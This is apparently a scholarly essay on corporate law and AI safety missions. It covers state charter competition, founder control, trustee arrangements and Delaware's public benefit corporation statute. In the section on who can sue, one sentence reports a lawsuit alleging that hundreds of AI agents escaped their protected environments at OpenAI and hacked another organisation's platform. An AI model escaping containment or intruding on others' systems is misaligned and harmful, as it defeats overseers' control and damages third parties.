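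In 2001, Daines compared companies by Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, using data from 1981 to 1996. Delaware companies had a higher q than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. He attributed the difference to Delaware's relative openness to takeovers, which would make its law valuable to shareholders. Guhan Subramanian confirmed the result with another method in 2004 but found no statistically significant advantage after 1996. In his data, from 1991 to 2002, smaller companies accounted for the effect. In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (2017), Eldar used data from 1994 to 2013 and found an advantage among large companies too.

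The disagreement may partly reflect the use of Tobin's q to measure company value. Tobin's q rises sharply when a company has few recorded assets, even if the law of its state of incorporation has no effect on its value. Better companies may also be more likely to choose Delaware. In *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell argued that the reported link between Delaware incorporation and higher value was fragile and did not show that one caused the other.

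Even if the Delaware premium were real, it would fit neither theory well. If every state were competing to please shareholders, the others should have caught up, and if every state were competing to please managers, Delaware should be little or no better for shareholders than its rivals. Kahan thinks a premium would suggest that other states were not competing effectively. Delaware could then attract both managers and shareholders with a good court and a fairly balanced law.

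In *The Delaware Delusion*, Anderson and Manns (2015) studied mergers to avoid comparing different kinds of company. When a Delaware company absorbs one from another state, the acquired assets come under Delaware law, and in the opposite case they leave it. Investors' returns did not differ significantly between the two kinds of deal. Delaware law therefore seemed to add no value over other states' law, which fits neither a race to the top nor a race to the bottom.

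In 2003, Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that companies were more likely to incorporate in their home state rather than Delaware if the home state had anti-takeover laws. Subramanian reported a similar result. If those laws reduce value, the pattern supports the view that managers choose protection at shareholders' expense.

Eldar and Magnolfi's *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* found, by contrast, that most companies deciding where to incorporate from 1995 to 2013 avoided laws that protected managers. Another problem with the older result is that almost any board can already deter a hostile bidder with a poison pill, which dilutes the bidder's stake by letting other shareholders buy stock at a discount. Kahan also found that anti-takeover laws had no significant effect on where companies going public incorporated, after accounting for the quality of a state's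 courts and the flexibility of its law. Overall, the Delaware evidence gives little support to a general race to the bottom.

### Nevada and the test of laxer law

Nevada offers a clearer test because its law differs more from Delaware's. Since 2001, its directors and officers have generally owed no damages for breaching their duties unless the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Nevada's protection applies unless the charter rejects it, whereas Delaware does not let even a charter provision remove liability for disloyalty. Barzuza (2012), in *Market Segmentation*, described Nevada as almost "liability-free" and argued that it was deliberately serving managers who wanted laxer law than Delaware offered.

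Dammann replied that companies might be able to obtain similar leniency under the Model Business Corporation Act. In his view, Nevada's reform mattered mainly because it changed the default rule for companies already incorporated there. This is a weaker criticism of competition between states, but the change is still a problem for shareholders who bought their shares under the old rule.

In the more recent *Nevada v. Delaware*, Barzuza focuses on how courts apply the law. In *McFarland v. Long*, two executives wrote their own pay contracts and signed each other's for ten years. They awarded themselves enough stock to raise their combined holding from 5 percent to 50 percent. The judge found that they had "milked" the company but dismissed the case because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing intentional wrongdoing. According to Barzuza, Nevada also denies shareholders access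 to the board minutes in which they might find such facts.

Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, disputes this and says the law still covers most self-dealing because most of it is intentional. The executives avoided liability, which is hard to reconcile with his statement, but one case is not enough to tell how often such claims fail. Nevada has since extended its protection to controlling shareholders, which makes it more relevant to founders who control their companies.

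Lax law may nevertheless suit some companies. Eldar matched each Nevada company with companies elsewhere of similar size, industry and ownership. Nevada law appeared to raise the value of the companies that had chosen it, most of them small, although its estimated effect across companies generally was zero or negative. He also found that share prices tended to rise when companies moved into Nevada between 1996 and 2013, though often by too little to rule out chance. He detected no loss from the 2001 reform in a sample of 106 companies.

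Eldar argues that lawsuits and takeover defence can cost a small company more than they are worth to its shareholders. Barzuza and David Smith found that Nevada companies corrected their published accounts unusually often, which suggests a less flattering explanation. Eldar responds that a fragile company may have a sound reason to save on legal costs. The corrections are consistent with both explanations, since a company might choose Nevada because it is fragile or because its managers have something to hide.

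A 2017 Nevada law allows a better comparison. The state's courts had continued to follow Delaware's in many cases, treating shareholders' interests as directors' main concern. The law, Senate Bill 203, rejected that approach and strengthened managers' protection from lawsuits. In *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026) compared changes at Nevada companies over the two years before and after the law with changes at other public companies in the same period. This difference-in-differences design removes fixed differences between the two groups.

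Tobin's q at the Nevada companies fell by more than 4 percent relative to the others. The fall was over twice as large at big companies as at small ones. Directors missed more meetings, boards became less independent and chief executives' pay rose further above that of their peers. The companies did not invest more in equipment or research, which they might have done if the law had freed them from short-term pressure. They did make more acquisitions, and investors thought those acquisitions were worse.

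Bennett and colleagues also found that Nevada shares fell by an abnormal 1.21 percent on the day the law took effect. This is weaker evidence than the two-year comparison, because investors had known about the bill for months and should have reacted earlier. The two-year comparison could still mislead if something else affected Nevada companies in the same years, though its result held when the researchers left out gambling companies and when they focused on companies that gained little from the 2017 federal tax cut.

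Eldar and Bennett's team partly describe different companies. Small companies that choose lax law may save enough on lawsuits to justify the choice, while large ones lose more when shareholders cannot hold managers to account. The finding on large companies is more relevant here because the leading AI developers are large. It also concerns a change the state made after investors had bought their shares, the situation in which the capture argument is strongest.

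Evidence on the latest moves is too limited to settle the matter. Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* examined 47 recent announcements and found average share-price reactions close to zero. But with so few companies, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 percent or more, which is larger than the 0.2 to 0.5 percent by which governance changes typically move prices.

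### People who neither choose the state nor buy the shares

Both sides measure success by the effect on shareholders. A safety mission is supposed to protect people who may never own a share, such as those a dangerous AI model could harm. Bebchuk's warning about third parties applies to them, but Bebchuk and Ferrell set that issue aside to focus on shareholders, as did most later research.

Suppose an AI company could adopt a charter rule that delays a product whenever tests reveal a serious danger. The rule would cost the company $50 million and spare the public an expected $500 million in harm. Without the rule, the company would pay only $10 million in damages, because much of the harm would be hard to trace or too large for the company to cover. The rule would therefore produce a net gain of $450 million for society but a net loss of $40 million for shareholders.

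Winter's theory predicts that the company will reject the rule because it reduces the value of the shares. States competing to maximise that value would have no reason to encourage the rule. On Cary's theory, the decision depends on what managers want, and managers who own shares or want to beat a rival may also reject the rule. Neither theory gives the public's $500 million any weight of its own, so even a race to the top that fully served shareholders could leave outsiders exposed.

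Pension funds and other diversified investors have their own reasons to fear an AI disaster, but they do not fully solve the problem. They would benefit from a safer AI company whether or not they bought its shares, so they have no reason to pay more for the shares. A founder who adopts the rule will therefore not get a higher share price for it.

Outsiders could still benefit under the capture theory, because a founder may value keeping the public safe as well as the private benefits economists usually consider, such as money, status or a secure job. A state that gives controllers more freedom would help that founder adopt the delay rule against investors' wishes. Like the Class F charter, that freedom would equally help a founder who wanted to release the product early, so the theory predicts how much discretion controllers will have but not how they will use it.

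Managers have long cited the interests of outsiders when asking for that discretion. Eldar quotes a proxy statement in which Warrantech, a company that moved from Delaware to Nevada, told its shareholders that Nevada law let directors facing an unwelcome bid consider employees, customers and society in general. The company also said the move might reduce lawsuits against its directors and officers. The law let directors consider outsiders' interests but gave outsiders no way to make them do so.

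Outsiders do not appear to have gained much from such permission. Bennett and colleagues found that companies' environmental and social performance worsened after Nevada's 2017 law gave directors more freedom to put others' interests ahead of shareholders'. Ratings of that performance are a crude measure, and these companies were not set up around a safety mission, so a committed founder might do better. The result is still evidence against the idea that weaker accountability to shareholders will, by itself, make companies treat everyone else well.

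Outsiders might have more influence over national law than over state law. Kahan notes that workers' and creditors' groups may be more influential in Congress than in Delaware, and that two leading candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination proposed federal corporate laws with strong protections for labour. People whom a future AI system might harm are harder to organise than workers, because they do not know whether they will be harmed. Safety regulation can protect them without changing corporate law.

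Reforms that answer Cary's complaint would not necessarily protect a safety mission. Barzuza proposes making Delaware's fiduciary duties a national minimum and requiring a majority of shareholders other than the controller to approve any move to another state. This would make it harder for founders to escape accountability to investors. But if a founder wanted to move because another state's law better protected a safety mission, investors who disliked the cost could use the same vote to stop the move.

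## The argument that charter freedom protects long-term missions

Investors who can vote down a costly safety measure may well do so. Defenders of charter freedom therefore want founders to be able to take that decision away from investors before anyone has to make it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Investors will press a company to give up safety measures that cost money.
2. Decision-makers whom investors cannot remove will resist the pressure.
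3. Freedom over the charter lets founders put such people in charge in advance.
4. No uniform rule would protect missions as well.

If all four claims are true, a state that stopped founders from entrenching control would also stop some of them from protecting a mission. The claim about investors is the oldest of the four. Corporate lawyers made a version of it decades before anyone founded an AI company.

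### Whether investors are too impatient

Short-termism means raising profits now in ways that reduce a company's value later, for example by cutting research. Martin Lipton, a lawyer known for defending boards against takeovers, has blamed it on shareholders since 1979. Lipton and Savitt (2007) warned that more shareholder power would leave directors "subservient to the whims of shareholders". Lipton (2013) accused activist hedge funds of looking for companies they could push for a quick profit, whatever the effect on long-term prospects.

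Bebchuk (2013), in *The Myth That Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value*, replied that insulation also has long-term drawbacks. Managers who cannot easily lose their jobs may work less hard, pay themselves more or buy other companies just to run a larger business, and a protected board may keep a poor chief executive for too long. Most of the studies he reviewed found lower value at companies that gave insiders more protection. One, which he wrote with Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell, compared companies from 1990 to 2003 by how many of six entrenching provisions each had. Weak companies may adopt more defences, so the pattern does not prove that the defences lowered value.

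Bebchuk also pointed out that public pension funds, whose obligations stretch decades ahead, generally want every director to face election every year. If insulating boards served the long term, these funds should favour it. In 2012, shareholder proposals to end staggered boards won more than 80 percent of the votes cast.

The evidence is mixed, but Cremers et al. (2017) conclude that hedge fund activism benefits the funds while reducing companies' long-term value. They also argue that a defence deters activists only if it firmly commits the company, for example through shareholder consent. This favours charter terms that investors accept over defences that a board later adopts alone.

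Roe (2013), in *Corporate Short-Termism*, doubts that the stock market is short-sighted overall. Investors have long paid high prices for companies such as Amazon whose profits lay far in the future, and in the dot-com bubble they paid too much. Managers also have short horizons. A chief executive lasted about seven years on average, so a typical one could expect three more years in the job and had reason to delay bad results until after leaving. Insulating such a person from investors could make a company more short-sighted.

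Investor pressure may also affect some kinds of spending more than others. Bebchuk describes a model in which managers overinvest in long-term projects because shareholders can see the spending and take it as a sign of confidence. In other models, managers neglect investments that shareholders cannot easily judge. An AI company under such pressure might build too many data centers, which investors can see, and spend too little on safety research. In that case, investors' impatience would be less of a problem than the difficulty of showing them what the research is worth.

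### Why patience does not make investors careful

Almost all of this work, like the research on competition between states, is about what is good for shareholders. Bebchuk explicitly sets aside the case for insulating boards to protect people other than shareholders, and says the best level of insulation is above zero.

Roe (2022), in *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, uses the chemical company DuPont to distinguish impatience from harm to outsiders. For six decades DuPont released a highly toxic chemical while making Teflon. It knew of the danger and refused inexpensive measures that would have reduced the pollution. Judges had praised the company for its long-term outlook, and a shareholder who held the stock for all sixty years made money from the pollution, even though DuPont eventually got caught. Roe concludes that the problem was an externality, a cost that a company imposes on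 others without paying for it, and that longer horizons would not have fixed it.

The mission argument can still hold after this correction, but only if it rests on a founder's concern for outsiders rather than on patience. Roe names two barriers that can stop a company from passing its costs to others: regulation that makes it pay, and its executives' consciences. Charter freedom can keep investors from overriding an executive's conscience, but this helps outsiders only if the executive cares about them and acts on that concern.

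### DeepMind's bid for independence

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to secure its mission after selling the company. Google bought it in 2014 for $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid*. Before the sale, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, 9to5Google reported. It provided for an ethics board with sole control over any artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that DeepMind built. The founders later sought a legal structure like a non-profit's, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021.

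Two years later, after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to speed up its work. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* that Hassabis, a co-founder, would become chief scientist of Google's parent company. His successor at DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

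This history supports the claim that founders need to secure control in advance. Once Google owned the shares, it had no need to give up power, and the founders had little to offer in return. The case is weaker evidence that investors oppose safety. Google rejected a change in who would govern DeepMind, and a commercial owner might do that even if it agreed with the founders about every risk. Independence would also have given the founders more power, however they used it.

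### Investors in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Investors responded to a particular safeguard in a dispute in early 2026. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* that Dario Amodei, the company's co-founder and chief executive, said it "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

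According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), investors told Anthropic's leaders that they still supported the company but urged a negotiated settlement. Some contacted people they knew in the Trump administration, hoping to prevent a ban on Anthropic's models at every Pentagon contractor. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, noted that the company's biggest backers were publicly silent. But Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, found that some investors held opposite views.

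Investors pressed for compromise when a safeguard threatened revenue, as the mission argument predicts. But they mostly pressed for talks, and the reports do not show that they would have voted to drop the safeguards. Amodei's refusal is evidence that a founder can accept a serious business risk for a stated principle. It was only one decision about how a customer could use a model, so it cannot show how he would treat a test result that delayed a product.

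### A founder's vision and the investors who doubt it

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) gives the best-developed account of why founders want control. It argues that control lets entrepreneurs keep pursuing their "idiosyncratic vision" when investors lose faith. This vision is a strategy that they sincerely believe will earn more than the market return, but whose value outsiders cannot fully observe or verify. Goshen and Hamdani therefore reject the common assumption that controllers mainly want to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense.

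Their main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and shut it down after he insisted on perfecting the design before producing anything. Investors also controlled his second company. When he again resisted starting production, they replaced him, renamed the company Cadillac and built the car he had designed. Ford kept control of his third company, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the great business successes. The story shows why a founder who has twice lost a company might refuse to risk losing another, but it does not prove that founders know best, because Cadillac succeeded as well.

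Investors also have a good reason to want control. They face agency costs, which are losses from someone managing their money badly or taking some of it. They often cannot tell whether a delay is due to bad luck, a sound plan that needs time or an incompetent founder. Goshen and Hamdani therefore treat ownership structures as compromises between the founder's freedom and the investors' protection. Dispersed ownership keeps agency costs low but gives a manager little freedom to pursue a vision. Dual-class stock gives the founder much freedom but exposes investors to high agency costs. A founder who holds a majority of ordinary shares has about as much freedom but more money at stake.

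Goshen and Hamdani want the law to enforce whichever compromise the parties choose. Suppose a bank needs more capital and could either issue shares, which would end its controller's majority, or sell a subsidiary. In their view, the board should sell the subsidiary even if issuing shares would be better for the company. They cite *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), in which a Delaware court held that directors had breached their duties by diluting a controller's votes to save the company from insolvency. If courts protect control this firmly, founders can rely on a charter that grants it.

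### When the vision costs investors money

Part of this theory applies to a safety mission. An AI founder may believe that a model is dangerous but be unable to prove it to investors, much as Ford could not prove that a better design was worth the wait. If investors can remove the founder at the first expensive delay, nobody will find out who was right. Investors can also knowingly accept such a founder when they buy their shares, and may pay less for those shares.

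But the founder in Goshen and Hamdani's theory is pursuing a vision that, if it succeeds, will make all shareholders richer in proportion to their holdings. Goshen and Hamdani distinguish this gain from benefits that only the founder enjoys, such as pride, fame or political power, and they assume that neither founders nor investors value control for its own sake. Their theory covers a founder who delays a model because a disaster would ruin the company, but not one who accepts a permanent loss to protect strangers, because then there is no extra profit to share.

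The market also tests a profit-seeking vision in a way that it may not test a safety mission. Sales eventually showed whether people wanted Ford's cars. If an AI company delays a model and no disaster follows, the delay may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Releasing a model without a disaster doesn't prove the decision was sound either, since the company may have been lucky. Founders could therefore be too cautious or too bold about safety for many years without the market correcting them.

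The founder's own investment creates another difficulty. Goshen and Hamdani prefer founders to hold a large share of the company, because this gives them the same financial interest as other investors. But that interest is a disadvantage when the mission requires giving up profit. A founder with a small stake loses little money when a safety measure reduces profit, and can more easily adopt it. Such a founder also loses little from waste, so investors have less protection from ordinary mismanagement.

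As the Class F charter showed, founder control does not oblige the founder to be careful. Goshen and Hamdani think courts should leave a controller's ordinary business decisions alone even when every other shareholder considers them hopelessly wrong. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) describes how a founder who is also chief executive may pursue a fanciful vision that increases the founder's personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk.

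### How long founder control helps: a worked example

Some safety measures are costly to the company but worthwhile for society. Founder control helps only while the founder is more likely to accept such measures than investors would be if they had the votes.

Suppose *p*, the share of safety measures the founder would accept, starts at 0.9 and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, as the founder grows richer, tires of delays or worries more about rivals. The share investors would accept stays at 0.4. After *t* years, *p* equals 0.9 × 0.9^*t*, which reaches 0.4 when *t* = ln(0.4 / 0.9) / ln(0.9), or about 7.7 years. From then on, investors would be the safer choice, although the founder would at first still accept nearly two measures in five.

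Suppose the company faces one such decision immediately and another each year after that, for a total of twenty. A sunset is a charter term that ends the founder's special votes after a set time or event. Here, it could transfer control to investors after the eighth decision. The table compares this with other arrangements, including independent trustees who would accept a measure 70 percent of the time.

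| Who decides | Measures accepted, on average, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Investors throughout | 8.0 |
| The founder throughout | 7.9 |
| The founder for eight decisions, then investors | 9.9 |
| Trustees throughout | 14.0 |
| The founder for three decisions, then trustees | 14.3 |
| Trustees who hear about only half the measures | 7.0 |

Permanent founder control does slightly worse than no founder control, because losses in the later years outweigh the early gains. The gap widens if the most dangerous models come last, because the founder is then least reliable when the decisions matter most.

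The sunset does not need a precise date. Ending founder control after five or twelve decisions would still produce about 9.7 accepted measures, because the founder and investors behave similarly near the crossover point. But a much faster or slower decline in *p* would move that point. If *p* fell by 20 percent a year, the founder's advantage would end after about 3.6 years, and if it fell by 5 percent, after about 15.8 years.

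If the founder never changes and *p* stays at 0.9, the company would accept 18 measures under permanent founder control but only 12 with a sunset after the eighth decision. Investors and the public cannot observe *p* directly, so they have to weigh the risk of removing a faithful founder against the risk of keeping one who has drifted. Evidence that a founder had stayed faithful could justify an extension. But if investors vote on the extension, they may prefer to end the control of a founder whose faithfulness to the mission has cost them the most money.

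Trustees change the result because their chance of accepting a measure does not fall in this example. They overtake the founder after about 2.4 years, and letting the founder make the first three decisions adds little. This advantage assumes that trustees do not drift and that management tells them about every measure. Trustees who choose their own successors might also drift, though more slowly. If management tells them about just half the measures, they can accept only 35 percent of the total, which makes them worse than investors.

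### Founders under the same pressure

One objection is that founders and investors may have similar interests. Most founders own stock, so a safety measure that lowers its price makes them poorer too. They also need investors' money to keep the company going, especially in AI, where computing is expensive.

Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that investors who provide money in stages effectively control whether the business continues, even when the founder makes every management decision. Suppose the founder in the example has to follow investors' wishes in half the decisions because the company is about to raise money. The founder's initial chance of accepting a measure falls from 0.9 to 0.65. The founder's advantage over investors still ends after 7.7 years, but it is half as large until then, so eight decisions under the founder add about one accepted measure instead of two.

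Rivals can pressure a founder even when investors don't. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, says that OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumor about a similar product from Anthropic. Mallaby writes that the incentives for gradual releases crumbled once the public had embraced ChatGPT. Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." Hassabis had wanted safety oversight of AI for years, but he still felt he had to respond to a competitor.

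Founders have some room to resist pressure from investors. Goshen and Hamdani note that entrepreneurs can bargain for better terms when capital is plentiful or they have a strong record. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) attributes the rise of founder-dominated public companies largely to venture capital, which let founders grow their companies before listing without giving up control in the stock market. Investors who have already put billions into an AI company may also be reluctant to punish it by withholding more, since that could destroy their own stake. A founder with secure votes can then hold out longer than one investors can dismiss.

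Trustees would own no stock to tempt them, but their company would still need money, customers and staff. In 2023, investors and employees put heavy pressure on OpenAI's non-profit board, although neither group could outvote it. Giving trustees the votes therefore matters most when the company can survive disappointing the people who finance it.

### Whether a uniform rule would do worse

Goshen and Hamdani argue that mandatory rules designed only to reduce agency costs would stop founders and investors from finding the balance that suits their company. A one-share, one-vote rule might suit a mature manufacturer but prevent a young company with an unusual plan from raising money. This is a good reason to let companies choose different terms when only the founder and investors bear the consequences. But people whom an AI system might harm did not agree to those terms, so the agreement between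 founder and investors is poor evidence that the terms are good for others.

Roe's preferred remedy for externalities, making companies pay for the harm they cause, is also a uniform rule, though of a different kind. It would apply even to companies whose founders never wanted a mission, whereas a charter restrains only companies whose founders chose to restrain them. It would also put careful companies at less of a disadvantage, because their rivals would face the same costs. Charter freedom remains useful where regulators are slow, or where a company discovers a danger before anyone else does.

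Corporate law also has options between complete freedom and a ban on unequal votes. A legislature could let founders give lasting control to independent trustees but limit how long founders may keep it themselves. In the worked example, this rule would prevent the long decline under a permanent founder while keeping the stronger protection that trustees provide. It would sometimes remove a founder who had stayed faithful to the mission, and lawmakers would have to define independence strictly enough to stop founders from appointing their friends.

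## What a public benefit corporation does and does not bind its directors to do

Delaware already offers founders a legal form meant for companies with a mission, the public benefit corporation (PBC). Its value depends on how far directors of an ordinary corporation can put other people's interests ahead of shareholders'.

### Craigslist and the limits of an ordinary corporation

Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, charged for job postings in some cities and for apartment listings in New York, and offered almost everything else for free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, together owned 71.6 percent of the shares, and the auction company eBay owned the rest. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, the two men used their board seats to adopt three measures against eBay. A poison pill made it hard for eBay to sell its stake as a single block.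 A staggered board ended eBay's power to elect one of the three directors by itself. An offer of new shares, which the two men accepted and eBay declined, cut eBay's stake from 28.4 to 24.9 percent.

Newmark and Buckmaster argued that the poison pill would protect craigslist's community mission after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Writing for Delaware's Court of Chancery in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) rejected this argument and cancelled both the pill and the share offer. He accepted that directors may promote other people's interests if this eventually creates value for shareholders, but held that they may not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly gives up on maximising that value. This limit bound the two men because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money.

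The decision left directors more freedom than this language suggests. Nobody had challenged the free listings, and courts review a poison pill more strictly than an ordinary business decision. Chandler wrote that under the business judgment rule, the court would not question directors' rational belief that higher wages or a particular culture would ultimately help shareholders. He also found that Newmark and Buckmaster had really adopted the pill to punish eBay.

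Chandler upheld the staggered board. Craigslist had moved from California to Delaware law in 2004, but eBay argued that California's rules, which barred staggered boards at unlisted companies, still protected it. Chandler held that Delaware law had governed eBay's rights since the move, which eBay had agreed to. Newmark and Buckmaster therefore lost the measure they had justified by their mission but kept one that let them exclude eBay from the board.

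### Why directors owe nothing to the wider economy

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made the opposite complaint, that a founder cared too little about harm to others. Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6 percent of Meta's equity but a majority of its votes. McRitchie argued that most of Meta's other investors owned shares across the whole economy, so its directors should have considered the damage its products did elsewhere. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, whatever else those shareholders own.

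A pension fund that fears an AI disaster can therefore vote its shares with the rest of its portfolio in mind, but it cannot sue directors for ignoring that portfolio. The duty McRitchie wanted might not have helped the public much. Laster cited Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock's objection that investors who own several competing companies can gain when all of them raise prices.

Laster, a Delaware judge, took harm to outsiders seriously but thought state corporate law was the wrong tool for preventing it. If Delaware tried to regulate such harm this way, companies that disagreed could incorporate elsewhere. His account of this charter competition supports the view that no state will achieve much by forcing companies to protect outsiders when the companies' controllers object. Delaware does require companies to obey other laws, however. Directors who knowingly violate a safety statute breach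 their duty of loyalty, even if the profit exceeds the fine.

*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* calls the result unsurprising but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on what boards may voluntarily do for outsiders. PBC status removes most of that doubt.

### What the benefit statute requires

Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute took effect on August 1, 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a law-school teaching text. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's current *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Reducing harm counts as a benefit, so a company can name AI safety. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated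 benefit, but does not rank or weight them.

The company in the earlier example could adopt a rule delaying dangerous products, at a net cost to shareholders of $40 million, and spare the public $500 million in expected harm. Directors of an ordinary corporation would have to argue that the rule would eventually pay for itself, perhaps by protecting the company's reputation. Directors of a PBC could adopt it while admitting that shareholders would lose money. They could also reject it if they doubted the $500 million estimate or thought a faster release would do more good.

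Section 365(b) protects both choices. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A court would ask whether any sensible person could have approved the decision, a test far easier to meet than a requirement to find the best balance. Under the same subsection, the benefit provisions create no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

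Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing the interests, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. A founder with billions of dollars in shares could therefore vote against an expensive safety measure and still count as disinterested. Unless the charter says otherwise, a disinterested director's failure to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on damages. If the charter waives damages for careless decisions, as Delaware allows, a successful plaintiff might get a court order but probably no money from the directors.

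Section 366 requires a report to shareholders at least every two years. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the report must give facts based on those standards and assess the company's success. The statute does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it, though a charter or bylaw can require either. An AI company could meet the minimum by reporting how many safety papers it had published and omitting the tests its models had failed.

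### Who can take directors to court

Under section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. At a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

The $2 million threshold applies at any listed company worth more than $100 million, because it is lower than 2 percent of the company's value. At a listed company worth $1.75 trillion, 2 percent would be $35 billion, but two hundred stockholders with $10,000 of shares each could meet the $2 million threshold together. If the same company were private, stockholders would need the full $35 billion, which probably only a few of its largest backers could meet. Listing on a stock exchange therefore makes the duty much easier to enforce.

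A campaign group could buy enough stock to sue, but for a derivative suit, section 327 generally requires the plaintiff to have already owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. Texas lets many companies set an ownership threshold for all derivative suits, so a company that moves there can create a barrier that it would not have in Delaware.

Investors who want less spending on safety can use the same right, because the directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. The threshold for suing is based on the size of a plaintiff's investment, whether or not the plaintiff supports the mission. They may be more likely to sue than safety campaigners, since they have money at stake and probably own more of the stock.

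People who own no shares cannot sue under section 367, however badly the company harms them. In November 2026, four nonprofits instead sued five AI developers in California under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another organisation's platform. The defendants include Anthropic and OpenAI, which are PBCs, and Google and Meta, which are not. The law applies to all of them, whatever their charters say. Attorneys general also oversee OpenAI's safety commitments, as Delaware News (2025) reported, but they became involved because of OpenAI's history as a nonprofit.

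Lawyers have generally described the balancing duty as untested, and no well-known decision has ordered a PBC's directors to strike a different balance. The lack of such a decision is weak evidence about whether directors have complied. Only a few PBCs have listed shares. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems, which sell eyewear, insurance and software and are much smaller than the leading AI companies. At a private PBC, a shareholder with 2 percent may be able to complain to the board directly. Anyone considering a lawsuit also faces a test that directors can easily pass.

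### How a company gives up the status

A company can also escape the duty by ceasing to be a PBC. The Delaware General Assembly's original 2013 act required two-thirds approval to stop being a PBC and 90 percent approval to become one. It also gave shareholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC appraisal rights, which let them demand a court-determined price for their shares.

In 2015, legislators lowered the vote needed to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) to two-thirds, but a company still needed two-thirds to stop being one. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) includes a section on these special votes. Legislators removed the vote requirements in 2020, and the section with the same number in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) covers only nonprofits. A PBC can now give up its status through an ordinary charter amendment, which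 takes a simple majority.

In 2020, Delaware made it easier for a public benefit corporation (PBC) to give up its status, which weakened shareholders who want to keep the mission. Holders of slightly more than a third of the votes could previously block the change, but now they need half. A founder with a majority of the votes and a cooperative board can therefore give up PBC status without anyone else's support. Founders can prevent this by writing a higher voting requirement into the charter. Some companies may be willing to try the form only because they can leave it. Veeva, already a listed company, became a PBC in 2021, the year after Delaware relaxed the rules.

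Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, abandoned a similar status in Nevada. The company was formed on March 9, 2023, according to state records in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). Peterson's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* reported that xAI had chosen to be a benefit corporation and promised a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an annual outside assessment and a published report, which is more than Delaware requires, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

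xAI dropped its public benefit corporation (PBC) status in May 2024, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change drew so little notice that Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a PBC a year later. The news came out later in 2025.

xAI's benefit corporation status lasted about fourteen months. There is no good evidence on whether it ever affected a decision about safety. But the people in control of xAI could remove the commitment with a filing that outsiders overlooked for a year, so it was a weak mission lock. Nevada's reporting rules for benefit corporations stopped applying once xAI gave up the status.

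### Permission for careful directors, cover for others

Supporters of the form value the freedom it gives directors, especially when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he would be a bad owner of a public forum. A PBC's board could have considered the public's interests too. An AI company's directors could use the same freedom to refuse a generous offer from a rival with weak safety practices.

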